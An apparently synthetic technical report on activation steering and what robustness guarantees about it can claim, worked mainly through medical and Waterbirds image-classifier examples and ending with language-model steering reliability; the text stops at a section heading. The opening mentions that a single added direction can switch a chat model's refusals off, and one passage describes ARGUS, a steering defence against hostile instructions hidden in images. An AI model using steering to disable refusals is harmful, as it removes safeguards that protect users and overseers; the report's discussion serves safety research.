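# Robustness guarantees for activation steering in safety-critical systems

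## What is activation steering, and what would a guarantee about it say?

Activation steering changes what a trained neural network does by editing its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it runs. The weights, which are the numbers set by training, stay the same. Most work on steering concerns large language models. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) recounts how adding a single direction to the activations can switch a chat model's refusals on or off. The same arithmetic works on image classifiers, where the method partly originated. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) traces it back to concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018 to test whether a classifier was sensitive to a given concept.

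Steering is attractive for safety-critical systems, meaning systems whose failure can injure or kill people, because it takes few resources. A hospital that finds a flaw in a diagnostic model could in principle correct it with one vector instead of collecting more data and training the model again. But engineers in these fields don't usually accept a correction just because it worked on the examples they tried. They want to know what will hold on new inputs, which requires a precise description of both the edit and the claim about it.

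### Layers, activations and a ruler

A neural network is a chain of calculations called layers. The first layer takes the input as a list of numbers (for a photograph, the brightness of each pixel in each colour) and computes a new list from it. The next layer does the same with that list, and so on until the last layer produces the output. The list a layer produces for a given input is called its activation, and it can be long. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 study discussed below, the activation for one patch of an image has 768 numbers.

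Steering cuts the chain at one layer. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, write the part before the cut as a feature extractor a, which turns an input x into an activation h = a(x), and the part after it as a head, here g, which turns the activation into an answer. The untouched network is g(a(x)). The steered network is

g(T(a(x))),

where T is the edit. In a language model there is one activation per token (a word or fragment of a word), and the edited activations feed into the calculations for later tokens, so the effect of an edit can build up as the text grows. An image classifier that reads one photograph and gives one label is simpler to reason about.

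A classifier that labels close-up photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant can learn to rely on rulers. Doctors often lay a ruler beside a lesion that they have diagnosed as cancer, to show its size, so rulers and cancer often appear together in the training photographs. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reports this pattern in the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). By the paper's own very rough count, 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones contained some sort of measure, and the networks it trained learnt to exploit this. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) lists rulers beside malignant lesions among the known artefacts of the ISIC2019 data set. *CAMEO* (2026), which presents a skin-diagnosis pipeline, had to mask out a ruler that recurs in the upper-right corner of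 photographs from another collection. *CAMEO* also cites an experiment by Bissoto and colleagues in which classifiers stayed accurate after the experimenters had removed the lesion itself from the picture.

Steering here is meant to make the classifier ignore the ruler. In the closest published experiments, Bareeva and colleagues steered ISIC2019 classifiers to ignore sticking plasters, skin markers and light reflections.

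### Finding the direction

Steering usually rests on the hypothesis that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations: photographs with a ruler sit further along that direction than photographs without one. The commonest way to estimate the direction is the difference of means. One collects activations for examples that show the concept and for examples that do not, averages each group, and subtracts:

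v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activation has only two entries and that the developer has photographs of two benign moles, each in a clean version and one with a ruler pasted in. The clean photographs give the activations (1, 1) and (3, −1), whose mean is (2, 0). The ruler photographs give (4, 3) and (6, 5), whose mean is (5, 4). Subtracting the clean mean from the ruler mean gives (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by that length gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8).

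Suppose the head computes the score h₁ + h₂ − 5 and outputs "malignant" whenever the score is above zero. Both clean photographs score −3, so the classifier correctly labels both moles harmless. With the ruler, they score 2 and 6, so it wrongly labels both malignant.

The developer needed pasted pairs because ordinary photographs with rulers show cancers more often than ordinary clean ones, so the difference of means between those two groups would have mixed "ruler" with "cancer". Bareeva and colleagues point out that even pairs are imperfect, because a pasted object hides whatever lies beneath it. They rely on large numbers of pairs to dilute this effect.

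*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises other common methods for language models. Activation Addition subtracts the activation for one prompt from the activation for a contrasting prompt. Contrastive Activation Addition averages these differences over many pairs of prompts. Another method applies principal component analysis to the differences and keeps the direction along which they vary most. One can also train a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates activations with the concept from activations without it, and use its weights as the vector. Pahde and colleagues warn against using a probe to find the concept's own direction, because a probe that maximises separation can pick up distracting patterns in the data.

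### Four ways to edit an activation

The plainest edit adds the vector:

h′ = h + αv.

The steering strength α sets how far the activation moves, and a negative α pushes it away from the concept. For the ruler photograph at (4, 3), α = −5 gives (1, −1), the score falls from 2 to −5, and the mole is classified as benign again. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses this formula for activations in the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model adds to.

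Addition moves every activation by the same amount, whether or not it contained any ruler to begin with. Directional ablation instead removes whatever an activation has along v, which must be a unit vector:

h′ = h − (v·h)v.

The dot product v·h measures how far h extends along v. For (4, 3) it is 4.8, and subtracting 4.8 times v leaves (1.12, −0.84), which has no extent along v. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes the two edits as the popular choices for language models. For image classifiers, Bareeva and colleagues set the extent along v to its average for clean photographs instead of to zero, using h′ = h − (v·(h − m))v, where m is the mean activation for clean photographs. In the example this gives (1.84, 0.12) and a score of −3.04, close to the −3 for the same mole without a ruler.

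A different kind of edit goes through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) the dictionary has 8,192 features for those 768-number activations. An encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, z = ReLU(Eh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = Dz + c. Training penalises the squared difference between ĥ and h, and adds a small penalty on the size of z so that most features stay at or near zero. If one feature turns out to respond to rulers, the engineer can set its value zⱼ to some other value s, decode, and put the result back into the network. Writing dⱼ for the feature's column in D and ε for the part of h that the autoencoder failed to rebuild, the edit comes to

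h′ = h + (s − zⱼ)dⱼ − ε.

So the edit moves the activation along dⱼ as intended, but it also removes ε. This loss can be small. *Mammo-SAE* (2025) replaced a mammogram classifier's activations with their rebuilt versions and found that AUC, a score for how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, dropped by less than 2%. Even so, the replacement changes the classifier before any steering.

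*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) avoids the problem by using dⱼ as an ordinary steering vector. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) does the same but scales the vector by the highest value the feature reached in training. Neither method isolates the feature completely. According to *Look Before You Steer* (2026), adding α times one feature's direction also shifts a neighbouring feature by about α times the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

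All of these edits can harm inputs that needed no correction. Imagine a real melanoma, photographed without a ruler, at (4, 2). Its score is 1 and the untouched classifier catches it. Adding −5v gives a score of −6. Ablation gives −4.6, and even the version that resets to the clean mean gives −2.92. All three edits miss the cancer, because the head reads malignancy partly along the direction that the edit suppresses. The remedy is to steer only when a condition holds:

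h′ = T(h) if r(x) = 1, and h′ = h otherwise,

where r might be a ruler detector, or a rule that triggers only when the classifier predicts a certain class. If the detector finds no ruler, the melanoma keeps its score of 1. In the ISIC2019 experiments of Bareeva and colleagues, removing the artefact directions from every photograph cut one network's accuracy on clean images from 83.3% to 61.0%, and the conditional versions brought it back to about 83%. The price is one more component that can be wrong. Their detectors sometimes failed to fire, and the correction then never happened. In language models the condition can apply token by token, as in the gating that *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) takes as its starting point.

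### The four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee about a steered model needs to specify the exact system, the set of inputs, the property and the level of confidence. If any of these is missing, it is hard to know what the guarantee rules out.

The system is everything that affects the answer: the weights, the layer, the edit and its strength, the vector v, any detector or autoencoder, and the steps that crop and resize the photograph. If a developer later recomputes v from new photographs, the guarantee still covers only the old system.

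The set of inputs is harder to specify. A doctor would understand "photographs with a ruler", but the phrase is too imprecise to use in a proof. A usable set might be all the images made by pasting any of twenty ruler drawings, at any position and angle, into one given photograph. Or it might be the stream of patients at a named clinic, treated as a probability distribution.

The specification has to require both that the ruler makes no difference to the diagnosis and that the steering is specific, for instance that the steered classifier still finds melanomas in clean photographs at a stated rate. A classifier that answers "benign" to everything would satisfy the first requirement. The lesion at (4, 2) shows why the second must be stated explicitly.

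A guarantee holds with certainty if it is proved for every input in the set, or with a stated confidence, such as 95%, if it is based on a sample.

### One classifier, four strengths of claim

Most of the evidence about steering consists of test results. For example, the developer pastes rulers into a thousand photographs, runs the steered classifier and counts how often the prediction changes. *S²COPE* (2026) reports a figure of this type for a correction that did not use steering, but filtered the data and retrained the probe that makes the prediction. Among malignant ISIC images that the classifier had got right, inserting a coloured patch caused errors in 74.9% of cases before the correction and 59.9% after it. This is useful evidence about those images with those patches. *SteerCheck* (2026), an audit of steering in language models with criteria registered in advance, explicitly avoids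 presenting its method as a safety guarantee.

A deterministic certificate covers every input in a declared set, including untested ones. Suppose someone has proved that, for one particular benign mole, every permitted placement of the ruler leaves h₁ between 4 and 6 and h₂ between 3 and 5. The unsteered score then lies between 2 and 6, so the classifier is wrong for every placement. Adding −5v shifts h₁ to between 1 and 3 and h₂ to between −1 and 1. The score now lies between −5 and −1, so the verdict is "benign" for every permitted placement. This proof requires no sampling. In a real network, the hard part is bounding what the layers before and after the steering step can do. The result also applies to only one photograph, so a different mole needs a new calculation.

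A statistical certificate limits the failure rate across a population of inputs rather than guaranteeing the result for every input. Suppose an engineer draws 300 photographs at random from the clinic's stream, pastes a ruler into each by a fixed random procedure, and finds that the steered verdict never changes. If the true failure rate were 1% or more, the engineer would see no failures less than 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.049). The engineer can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. This is a certificate rather than just a test result because the photographs were drawn at random from a declared population. The claim no longer applies if the clinic buys a new camera that changes that population.

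Many of the theorems one meets in papers on steering are of yet another type, the conditional guarantee, which holds only if some learned component is correct. The ruler case has a neat one. Suppose that adding a ruler moves the activation exactly along v, from h to h + tv for some amount t. Ablation then gives

h + tv − (v·(h + tv))v = h − (v·h)v.

Because t no longer appears, the steered classifier gives the same answer whatever the size of the ruler's effect, for every photograph and every possible head. The proof is valid, but its premise already fails in the invented example. The ruler moved one mole by (3, 2) and the other by (3, 6), and neither shift points exactly along (0.6, 0.8).

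Bareeva and colleagues measured how far the premise fails in a real network. They superimposed light reflections on ISIC photographs and compared the true change in the activation with the estimated vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.62 for their best estimate and 0.33 for their worst. When a shift has a cosine of 0.62 with v, ablation leaves the square root of 1 − 0.62² of its length, which is about 78%. At 0.33 it leaves about 94%. A theorem that promised complete invariance would be describing a network rather unlike this one. (The leftover shift need not change any diagnosis. It is simply outside what the theorem covers.)

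*ARGUS* (2025), a defence against malicious instructions hidden in the images and other material that a multimodal model reads, shows the same structure in a working method. A learned boundary separates activations in which the model follows the user from activations in which it follows the intruder, and the method computes the strength just large enough to carry an activation across the boundary to a chosen margin τ. For a boundary w·h + b = 0 with w of unit length, solving for the strength gives

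α = (τ − w·h − b) / (w·v).

The steered activation is then certain to lie on the right side of the boundary. Whether the model obeys the user depends on the boundary being in the right place, which the algebra does not establish.

A theorem can be narrower than it sounds even when its premises don't include a learned detector. Mishra and colleagues prove that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that an ordinary prompt could produce. The result applies to any two distinct prompts and to a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) with certain smooth internal functions, random starting weights and a finite amount of training, steered with a difference-of-means vector. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random starting weights. But the theorem rules out only exact equality between activations. Two activations can differ in the tenth decimal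 place and lead to the same text, so the theorem doesn't establish whether a prompt could elicit the same words or whether those words are safe.

### Robust in which sense?

The word "robust" adds to the confusion, because papers on steering use it for at least three different things.

Robustness can mean that the model's output stays the same when its inputs change. For example, the steered classifier gives the same answer when the light is dimmer, the camera is different or the ruler lies at another angle. This is the usual meaning in research on image classifiers, and it applies to a network whether or not anyone steers it.

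Robustness of the steering effect is a separate property, which concerns whether the edit has the intended effect from one input to the next. A strength of −5 may be right for one photograph, too weak for a second and so strong for a third that it erases signs of cancer. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which a fixed strength under-steered some inputs and over-steered others. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* cites 2024 work by Tan and colleagues that documented anti-steering, where the edit pushes the behaviour the wrong way.

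A guarantee could also cover errors in the vector. Any v comes from a finite and partly mislabelled set of examples, so its direction is slightly wrong. An error e in the vector puts the activation αe away from its intended position. If the head's score can change by at most L per unit of distance, the score is off by at most L times the length of αe. In the two-number example L is √2, so with a strength of −5 an error of length 0.1 shifts the score by at most 0.71. That shift is harmless when the score is −5 but could be dangerous when it is −0.5, because it could make the score positive. For a deep network, a bound based on a single L is usually far too pessimistic, because the head's score changes much more in some directions than in others. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* attributes steering failures to such sensitive directions, along which the model's loss curves sharply.

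Success in one sense implies little about success in the others. For example, if the steering strength is zero, the classifier is perfectly robust to errors in the vector because the vector has no effect, but it still labels every mole pictured with a ruler as malignant.

### "Certified" by whom?

In this report, a certificate is a proof or statistical bound for a given specification, which anyone with the model and the mathematics can check. Regulatory certification is a decision by an authority or assessment body to allow a product to be used for a stated purpose. It covers matters outside the scope of any theorem about a network, such as how the manufacturer handles complaints and who reads the output.

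A system can have market approval without a proof of robustness, or a proof without approval. Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, studied how a network that already had market approval performed on suspected melanomas in Australian primary care clinics. Its performance there still needed to be measured after approval. Similarly, a proof that a small steered classifier ignores every ruler in a declared set would not by itself bring any hospital closer to permission to use it. A manufacturer might submit the proof as one piece of evidence among many, but the assessor would still have to judge whether the declared set resembles the rulers that doctors use.

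## How are vision models steered, and how well does it work?

Most work on steering vision models tries to correct classifiers that have learnt to rely on something that merely accompanied the right answer in their training data, like the ruler in the skin-lesion photographs. Researchers also steer robot models that act on camera images, but there is more evidence on classifiers, much of it from a few shared benchmarks.

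The most common benchmark is Waterbirds, which places photographed birds on backgrounds from other photographs. Most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so a classifier can score well on average by using the background and ignoring the bird. Such a classifier fails on images like a duck in a bamboo forest. Researchers therefore sort the test images into four groups, one for each pairing of bird type and background, and report the lowest group accuracy alongside the overall accuracy.

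### Switching off features in CLIP

CLIP is an OpenAI model trained on images paired with text. It turns images and phrases into vectors, which point in similar directions if the image and phrase match. It can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "A photo of a waterbird" and picking the closest. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of CLIP's image encoder. These autoencoders represent activations of 768 numbers using dictionaries of 49,152 features, which the researchers used to suppress misleading cues.

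Joseph and colleagues start with two sets of training images, one with the cue and one without. For each feature, they compute the average activation in each set, and they select the feature if its average is higher with the cue by more than a threshold τ. They then set all the selected features to zero whenever the model runs. A low τ selects many features, including some that are only slightly more active with the cue, and a high τ selects few or none. They tried values from one millionth to 1 at every layer and compared the results on validation images. Their strict rule selects the threshold that does best on both overall and worst-group accuracy. Their relaxed rule prioritizes worst-group accuracy and allows a drop of up to 4% in the other groups.

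Unsteered CLIP classified 68.81% of the Waterbirds test images correctly, but only 22.43% of those in the worst-off group. The best strict edit, at layer 2, raised the worst-group figure to 24.61%. The best relaxed edit, at layer 5, raised it to 36.6% and overall accuracy to 70.07%. Joseph and colleagues do not list the losses group by group, but their percentages fit the standard test set of 5,794 images, with 642 in the worst-off group. On that basis, the model with the relaxed edit classified an estimated 91 more images correctly in the worst-off group and 18 fewer in the other three groups combined. That loss was small, but the steered model still misclassified nearly two thirds of the worst-off group.

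The results were better on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits in which blond hair is a misleading cue for gender. Worst-group accuracy rose from 77.78% to 81.11% under the strict rule and to 86.67% under the relaxed one. Judging by the percentages, the group probably has only 180 faces, so the strict rule's gain would be six more faces classified correctly.

A threshold that does best on validation images can still do harm on new ones. With one of the autoencoders, the strict edit at layer 2 raised overall accuracy on Waterbirds to 71.95% but lowered the worst-off group to 21.65%. (The paper's summary table pairs that 71.95% with the 24.61% from a different autoencoder, which makes the layer look better than it was.)

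The controls suggest that the selected features matter. Switching off random features never changed accuracy on the worst-off group in Waterbirds by more than about a third of a percentage point, and applying the same selection rule to the network's own neurons did not change it at all. But the rule has the drawback section 1 described for ordinary photographs of rulers. Most images with water also contain a waterbird, so a feature that responds to the bird can pass the test for a feature that responds to water.

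Joseph and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word on an object and CLIP labels the image with that word. They compared each photograph with a copy that differed only in having text added. Then they switched off 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary, in the last layer. Accuracy on three collections of attacked images rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 percentage points. Another defence, which adds a learned token to the text prompt, reached 73%, 66% and 83% on the attacked images. Joseph and colleagues tested their defence but did not prove that it works for other words, fonts or positions, so an attacker could search for one that defeats it.

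Most features also steer the model poorly. The researchers sampled 12,000 features from the last layer and pushed each to a very high value, with 5,000 concepts as CLIP's possible outputs. Only 1,322 passed the study's steerability test, which roughly requires a feature to concentrate the output on ten concepts or fewer. Some of the others had little or no effect, and some spread the output over hundreds of concepts.

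### Concept circuits and the random-feature control

A more elaborate method chooses features by tracing how they influence one another. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, use a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it expresses an activation as a few active features, but it learns to predict what the network computes next, at that layer and at later ones. They use these features to build a concept circuit for an image, a graph whose nodes are features and whose edges estimate how much each feature contributes to later ones. Each estimate is the feature's activation multiplied by the rate at which the later feature changes with it. They then keep only the most influential nodes and edges.

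For Waterbirds, they began with a simple classifier trained on CLIP's final activations. They extracted one circuit from training images with water backgrounds and another from training images with land backgrounds. They reasoned that features in both circuits identify the bird, while features in only one identify the background. During testing, they replaced every feature found in only one circuit with its average value.

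Accuracy on waterbirds on land, the group with the lowest accuracy, rose from 48% to 71%. Accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%, presumably because the land background had been helping the model recognize them. SpLiCE, an earlier method in which a person selects background concepts such as "bamboo", reached 60% on waterbirds on land. An ordinary sparse autoencoder with the same automatic selection reached 53%.

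Chen and colleagues also replaced the same number of features chosen at random from the highly active ones. Accuracy on waterbirds on land fell from 48% to 22%, and accuracy on landbirds on land rose to 100%. Most likely, the random edit removed evidence about the bird and made the classifier rely even more on the land background. Choosing the wrong features can therefore make the original fault much worse. Random edits probably looked harmless in the study by Joseph and colleagues because only a small fraction of the dictionary's 49,152 features is active at any one place in an image.

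The paper gives accuracies only for the two groups with land backgrounds, as the SpLiCE paper did. That leaves out waterbirds on water, where the edit may have been most likely to reduce accuracy. Since most of the water images show waterbirds, a feature for webbed feet could appear only in the water circuit, and the method would then average it out along with the features for waves. Chen and colleagues tested their edit only on this benchmark and proved no guarantees about it. Research on certified circuits in vision networks is separate.

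*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives better evidence on side effects, though for a different task. It covers seven ImageNet classes with known misleading cues, such as graffiti on freight cars. For each class, the researchers drew a circuit for a single image, identified the misleading feature by eye and switched it off. The network became better at telling real members of the class from images that showed only the cue, with mean AUC rising from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall ImageNet accuracy slipped from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that analyses all the training images of each class reached an AUC of 0.917. Switching off one feature found in one image therefore gave most of the improvement, at least for cues that a person can recognise, though the evidence is again limited to test scores.

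### Editing too late

Any of these edits can come too late, after the cue's influence has spread through the network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured when that happens. They paired each image with a version that lacked the cue, for instance the same bird with the background replaced, and ran both through the network. Then, for one layer at a time, they copied the activations at the cue's location from the cue-free run into the original run and let the network finish. They scored each layer by

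W = (original score − score after copying) / (original score − score for the cue-free image),

where each score is the one for the class that the network originally predicted. If W is near 1, replacing the activations at that location undoes the cue's effect. If it is near 0, the replacement achieves almost nothing.

The tests ran a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a transformer (ViT-B/16) on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, a set of car pictures in which both the scene and an accompanying object are misleading. W fell to a low value and stayed there for several layers in 86.2% to 93.1% of the image–cue pairs, depending on the network and dataset. Wang and Lu call this evidence lock-in. Its median onset ranged from 57% to 66% of the way through the network.

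In the paper's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, "removed" means that the researchers erased a cue after the network had processed it, and only from its original location. The cue still had an influence, but by that stage its information had reached other locations, which the edit left unchanged. An edit to all locations at once might still remove its influence. Removing the cue from the image before the network processed it did lower the class score, because the study included only cues for which this was true.

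Wang and Lu's remedy, Evidence Reset, picks a layer before lock-in separately for each image, and a trained module fills in what the activations there would have been without the cue. Averaged over the two networks, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 75.8% to 93.8%, while overall accuracy fell from 96.8% to 96.3%. Using the best single layer for every image gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% to 77.3%. Wang and Lu report these measurements but do not prove a theorem. The method also needs a mask that marks the cue in every image. Waterbirds supplies these masks, but a hospital's photographs usually would not come with them.

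The methods' Waterbirds scores can't be used to rank them because the methods were applied to different models. Wang and Lu started from networks fine-tuned on the benchmark, Chen and colleagues from a simple classifier on top of CLIP, and Joseph and colleagues from unmodified CLIP. The findings on layer depth are reasonably consistent, though. Joseph and colleagues got their best results for backgrounds at layers 2 and 5 of 12 (counting from 0) and for blond hair at layers 7 to 9. They suggest that diffuse features such as backgrounds are easier to isolate early, before the network mixes them with others.

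### VS2 and its proposition

The researchers in all these studies knew which cue they wanted to remove. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes Visual Sparse Steering (VS2), which doesn't require that knowledge and aims only to make CLIP more accurate. The paper also proves a result about the edit.

VS2 works on the activation h that CLIP's image encoder produces in its final layer. A sparse autoencoder computes the features z of that activation and keeps only the k largest. VS2 multiplies these by a number γ greater than 1, decodes the result and subtracts the ordinary reconstruction. With ĥ = Dz + c as in section 1, the offset c cancels, which leaves the steering vector

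v = (γ − 1)Dz.

VS2 then adds λv to h, where λ is a second setting, and rescales the sum to the original length of h. The proposition describes the activation just before rescaling. Since Dz equals ĥ − c, and ĥ equals h minus the reconstruction error ε,

h + λv = h + α(h − c) − αε, with α = λ(γ − 1).

The term α(h − c) is the intended move. The offset c lies close to μ, the average activation in the training data, so the move pushes each image away from the average image and exaggerates whatever is distinctive about it. The term αε is the error that the autoencoder introduces. Its length is exactly

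α · √FVU · ‖h − μ‖,

where FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained, is ‖ε‖² / ‖h − μ‖². An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction. Above 1, the autoencoder does worse than if it had returned the average activation every time.

Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one autoencoder on three data sets together, and steering improved accuracy on the two where the error was shorter than the intended move. The ratio of the error's length to the move's length is the square root of the FVU. On CIFAR-100 (small pictures of everyday things), the FVU was about 0.21, so the error was roughly 46% as long as the move, and accuracy rose by 3.56 percentage points. On Tiny-ImageNet, the FVU was 0.44 and the error roughly 66% as long as the move, and accuracy rose by 3.09 points. On CUB-200 (bird species), the FVU was 1.93 and the error roughly 139% as long as the move, and accuracy fell by 2.95 points.

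The proposition holds for every image from any source, and the system can compute the error while it runs. Few theorems about steering offer that much. The proposition establishes how far the edit departs from a pure push away from the average activation, but not whether such a push leads to the correct class. For the duck in the bamboo forest, the distinctive part of the image may well be the bamboo, in which case the edit would exaggerate the bamboo even with a perfect autoencoder. With ε = 0, the edit also reduces to h + α(h − c), which one could compute from the average activation without an autoencoder.

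One could extend the result to the predicted class by checking whether its score leads the others by more than the autoencoder's error could have shifted the scores. This would show that the error did not determine the prediction, though the prediction could still be wrong.

Chatzoudis and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder learns the features that are useful for rebuilding activations, which may not be the ones that matter for the task. To measure the difference, they used the true labels of similar training images to choose which features to amplify. With the more accurate of two CLIP models, this increased the gain on CIFAR-100 from 4.12 to 21.44 points. When they replaced the true labels with CLIP's own guesses, the gain was 15.18 points. Using the same guesses to steer CLIP's activations directly, with no autoencoder, gained 15.01 points, so most of the benefit came from the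 similar images.

### The gate that turns steering off

Because FVU is available for each image, VS2 can use it as a gate. If the value exceeds a threshold, the system leaves the activation alone and returns CLIP's ordinary answer. The researchers set the threshold on unlabelled training images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, for example at the value that 90% of those images stay below. They then tried the gate on data sets that the autoencoder had never met. These are some of the accuracies at the 90% setting, in per cent:

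| Data set | No steering | Always steered | Steered with gate | Share of images steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.07 | 64.63 | 64.27 | 99.93 |
| Aircraft | 24.87 | 18.57 | 24.87 | 0.00 |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.79 | 45.78 | 51.80 | 0.11 |
| Food101 | 80.72 | 81.06 | 80.72 | 0.00 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.61 | 30.76 | 30.39 | 54.20 |

On the aircraft and scene photographs, steering would have lowered accuracy by about six points, and the gate prevented the loss by turning steering off almost entirely. On the food photographs, it gave up a small gain in the same way. The EuroSAT result is more troubling because the gated system did worse than either steering every image or steering none. By subtraction, steering the images that the gate let through lost 1.22 points of accuracy, while steering those it held back would have gained 0.37. On this dataset, a low reconstruction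 error did not indicate that steering would help.

The two accuracy figures in the CIFAR-100 row also cannot both describe the same system on the same images. They differ by 0.36 points, but if the gate excluded only 0.07% of the images, it could not have changed accuracy by more than 0.07 points.

The gate is not a certificate in the sense of section 1, because its threshold controls how often the system steers on familiar images but does not limit how often the steered answer is wrong. For safety-critical use, Chatzoudis and colleagues advise combining the gate with an audit of each class and with validation on the task itself. They add that a mismatch between the autoencoder's features and safety-critical attributes may be hard to detect in advance. Their tests cover nine general image collections, none of them medical.

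### Removing artefacts from medical images

Methods for removing artefacts are older than this use of sparse autoencoders. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language, introduced Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). Its experiments included the image classifier VGG-16 on ImageNet. One variant, A-ClArC, adds the artefact to examples of every class and retrains the network, so that the artefact no longer separates the classes. Adding artefacts to the images themselves worked for some very conspicuous ones but had little effect otherwise. When the artefact was instead represented as a direction in the activations, at the best layer, the retrained network did almost as well on contaminated images as on clean ones.

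The other variant, P-ClArC, removes the artefact's direction while the network runs, using the edit from section 1 that resets the extent along v to its average for clean photographs. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains why this variant needs no retraining. Suppose rulers appear only beside malignant lesions in the training data. A-ClArC adds the ruler to every activation, which would make the existing head label benign moles as malignant, so it has to retrain the head. P-ClArC removes the ruler, leaving activations like those of clean photographs, which the head already handles correctly.

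That argument assumes that the direction carries nothing except the artefact. In the skin-lesion networks of Bareeva and colleagues, it evidently carried diagnostic information too, which is why P-ClArC harmed performance on clean images so much. Their conditional edit, Reactive Model Correction (R-ClArC), repaired the damage. They propose extending the same principle to other correction methods and using finer conditions, such as whether the artefact contributed to the prediction. They tested the method on particular collections of skin images and did not prove that the condition triggers whenever it should.

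Newer medical work uses sparse autoencoders, and some of it has AI agents choose the features. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a classifier for pneumothorax, a condition in which air around the lung makes it collapse. In the training data, every patient with the condition has already been treated with a chest drain. A classifier that learns to detect drains would look accurate but miss untreated patients, who need it most. For each candidate feature, an agent receives a row of chest X-rays marked where the feature is most active, and judges whether the marked structure is a spurious cue. The cues listed in its instructions include drains, wires, pacemakers and text printed on the image. The instructions also list signs that staff took the X-ray with portable equipment or with the patient lying down. These signs may well indicate how ill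 the patient is, though they are not evidence of a collapsed lung. Whether to suppress them is a clinical judgement, and the agent's mistakes would carry over into the steered classifier.

*Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) applies feature steering to models that write radiology reports, and describes itself as the first study to do so. It changes one feature at a time and records which types of clinical error become more or less common. Reports are a harder target than yes-or-no diagnoses because a report can omit a finding, invent one or put it in the wrong lung, and an edit that reduces one type of error may increase another. The study therefore scores the steered reports on several clinical measures. These test results are evidence that steering works or fails on the reports tested, but they don't guarantee what the model will write about the next patient.

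## What happens to steering when inputs or calibration data change?

The developer uses calibration data to compute the steering vector and to choose a layer and a strength. Either this data or the inputs users later supply can differ from what the developer expected. The experiments in this section all use open language models with 1.5 to 30 billion weights, so their exact failure rates may not carry over to larger systems.

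### One vector, opposite effects

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to examine in detail how the effect of one vector varies from input to input. They steered two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the sets came from a collection that Anthropic had language models write to test for traits such as willingness to accept correction or preference for an immediate reward. Each question has two options, only one of which expresses the trait.

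For each set, they computed a difference-of-means vector from 40% of the questions and tested it on another 50%. They scored each answer by

m = logit(option with the trait) − logit(other option),

where a logit is the raw score that a model gives a candidate token before it converts the scores into probabilities. They measured m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of that line is the steerability. A positive slope means that more steering produces more of the trait, and a negative slope means that it produces less.

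In several of the sets, almost half the questions had a negative slope, which an average can hide. If half the questions had a slope of 3 and the other half −1, the average would be 1, and a developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the vector worked.

Part of the variation came from details unrelated to the trait, such as whether the option expressing it was labeled A or B, or began with "Yes" or "No". This bias appeared even though Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels in the calibration data, and its direction differed between traits. Switching models would not necessarily help, because the traits that were hard to steer in Llama tended to be hard to steer in Qwen too (rank correlation 0.77).

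They also changed the prompts, adding instructions that told the model to show more or less of the trait. Vectors that had worked on the original prompts mostly kept working, although their effect was weaker on average. The rank correlation between steerability before and after the change was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors also transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis on the causes of these failures, summarises the finding by saying that vectors generalise best when the model already shows the target behaviour. This is awkward because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it does not already show.

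Changing the format of the calibration prompts does not seem to make steering reliable. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun et al., 2025) compared seven types of prompt. All seven had a positive effect on average, but the effect varied widely across inputs and was often the opposite of what was intended. No type was clearly better than the rest.

### Reworded questions

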